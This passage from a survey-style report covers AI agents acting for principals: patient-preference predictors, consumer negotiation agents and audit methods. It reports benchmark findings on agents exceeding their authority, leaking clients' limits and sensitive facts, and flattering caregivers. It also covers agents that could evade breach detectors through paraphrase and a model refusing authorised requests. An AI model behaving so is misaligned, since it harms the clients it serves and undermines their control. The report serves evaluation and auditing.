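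Predictions based on other people's records can be unfair. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. The predictions of a model trained on such records could reflect that mistrust even for a patient who doesn't share it.

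Feedback-based learning suits this job badly, because the people giving the feedback would be relatives or staff. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested how language models respond when a caregiver, such as a patient's adult child, asks for the worse of two options. The caregiver expresses fear or guilt in some versions and stresses whether the care is manageable in others. Training on caregivers' approval would tend to reward a model for agreeing to such requests, even though the patient bears the consequences.

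Researchers have also proposed reward-based systems. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) describes a hypothetical application that doctors could consult, which would learn a utility function for each patient. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) estimates patients' preferences from a questionnaire and uses them to balance several outcomes, for example when deciding whether to prescribe opioids for pain. This approach is useful for long courses of treatment, when a system has to plan ahead and the patient can still answer questions.

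For S, predicting her own considered choice is the better aim, with the decision left to whoever has legal authority to make it. This is the clearest exception to Benthall and Shekman's advice. The exception doesn't cover patients who never formed relevant preferences, such as infants, because they have no considered choice to predict. A system serving them would need some account of what is good for them.

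### Negotiating for a consumer

Suppose a client asks an AI agent to negotiate a credit from her internet provider and tells it never to accept less than $145. The provider offers $140. The agent replies that she would settle for $165 but needs at least $145, and the provider then offers $145. The client sees a deal that meets her minimum and beats the first offer, so she may well give it a high rating. But the agent told the provider her minimum, which probably cost her money.

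*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces a negotiation test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. Its 1,764 scenarios pair each of 252 situations, such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales, with each of seven opposing tactics. A simulated client states a limit, a better price that the agent may accept without asking, and sometimes documents that it must not share without permission. A program plays the other side by fixed rules, so the same actions always have the same effect. If the agent reveals the client's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and does not change its offer.

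Liu turns five duties into rules that a computer can check against the record of each negotiation. Loyalty, authority and confidentiality count towards the main score, and the table shows how often 17 open-weight models breached them. Liu reports separately on candour, such as not misstating an offer to the client, and on diligence, such as escalating a complaint when a company stonewalls.

| Duty | What counts as a breach | Share of negotiations, lowest to highest model |
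|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Agreeing to a deal worse than the client's current limit | 1–26% |
| Authority | Accepting an offer or sharing a document without the required approval | 2–23% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing the client's limit | 2–80% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing a sensitive fact, such as a diagnosis | 3–33% |

Confidentiality also covers weaknesses in the client's position, such as a deadline. The program detects sensitive facts by searching the agent's messages for distinctive text, such as an account balance. It detects breaches of authority by checking whether the client approved the step beforehand. An agent can therefore breach its authority by accepting a good offer if the client had asked to be consulted first.

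Across all the models, 48 per cent of deals involved at least one breach, and 29 per cent of those deals still gave the client better terms than her limit. Models that reached more deals also tended to obey the rules more often, so the number of deals is a reasonable way to compare models but a poor way to judge any single deal.

The tasks were feasible. A simple program that never revealed anything and asked for approval when necessary got the right outcome without a breach in 92 per cent of scenarios, while the best language model did so in 75 per cent. On average, the program gained 70 per cent of what a faithful agent could have won above the client's limit. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, the gain fell to zero.

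These figures depend on an opponent that exploits every disclosure, and Liu notes that current language models often fail to do so. The scenarios are synthetic, and the models had at most 120 billion parameters. Nobody has checked the automatic detectors by hand, and they miss paraphrases, so an agent that hinted at the limit could pass.

These duties would be hard to teach by any of the three routes. Transcripts of skilled negotiators seldom record what their clients had authorised, so a system that copied them couldn't learn when to ask for authorisation. Clients rarely see the messages, so their ratings depend on the deal. A reward for a better price would discourage the system from revealing the client's limit, at least against opponents who exploit it, but it would also favour a good deal that the client had not authorised. A designer could subtract points for every breach the program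 detects, but the system might then learn to disclose things in words the program misses.

Rules outside the learned policy can enforce some of the duties. In a test on one model, code that Liu added to block unauthorised commitments prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements. The code did not significantly increase the share of fully faithful results, because it did not inspect the agent's messages. A checklist of fiduciary duties in the prompt also made no significant difference. Another set of instructions reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 per cent.

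The best design for a negotiator is probably a simple reward for the terms of the deal, with separate controls on what the agent may accept and disclose. These controls need the client's current instructions. In about a third of Liu's situations the client tightened her limit during the negotiation, and 13 per cent of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. When the agent is unsure, it can ask the client, as in an assistance game. Asking takes one turn in this test, far less than an hour of research into portfolios.

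A company can also write such duties into its contract with the client. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) provides a sample contract, a file recording what the user has authorised, and 47 scenarios for testing whether an agent complies. Fixed rules check details such as whether the agent gave the user a chance to confirm a transaction, and a language model judges the whole response. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, passed the final judgement in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In the failures Greenwood highlights, the model refused requests that the user had authorised.

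Greenwood acknowledges that GPT-4o mini was a stand-in for a finished product, that the scenarios were hand-picked, and that nobody had measured how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs. The check for conflicts of interest applied to only two of the 40 consumer scenarios, so passing both is weak evidence of loyalty.

### What an auditor could check

An auditor can examine the training data, any separate reward model, the constraints and the system's conduct. The most useful questions depend on whether the system learned the principal's interests from behaviour, feedback or a reward function.

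| | Copying behaviour | Training on feedback | Learning a reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Whose decisions are these, and were they sound? | Who gave the ratings, and what did they know? | What did the designer assume about people's mistakes? |
| Reward model | None | None | Does it overrate the options the system picks? |
| Constraints | What does the system do when its usual action is forbidden? | Can a client's approval override a rule? | Does the system look for ways around the rules? |
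| Conduct | Does it act sensibly in cases missing from the records? | Does it treat some clients worse than others? | Does it adapt properly when conditions change? |

For an investment adviser, the auditor can read the estimated θ, ask the client whether the resulting portfolio suits her, then raise a fund's fee and see whether the recommendation changes. For a patient predictor, the auditor can hold back some of a person's answers about treatment and test whether the system predicts them. The predictor may have no reward model to inspect, but the auditor can check whether the person agreed to the use of each source.

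To audit a negotiator, the auditor needs every message the agent sent and the client's instructions when each was sent. Without the instructions, the auditor can't tell whether a deal was authorised. Liu's method can also measure harm in a simulator by replaying a negotiation with and without the sentence that revealed the client's limit.

The auditor also has to read enough records. If 2 per cent of negotiations involve a breach, the auditor must read about 150 randomly chosen records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Random sampling is less likely to find harm that falls on a small group, like the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' experiments. An auditor who suspects such harm should draw a separate sample of vulnerable clients, or run the same request several times while changing only the description of the client.
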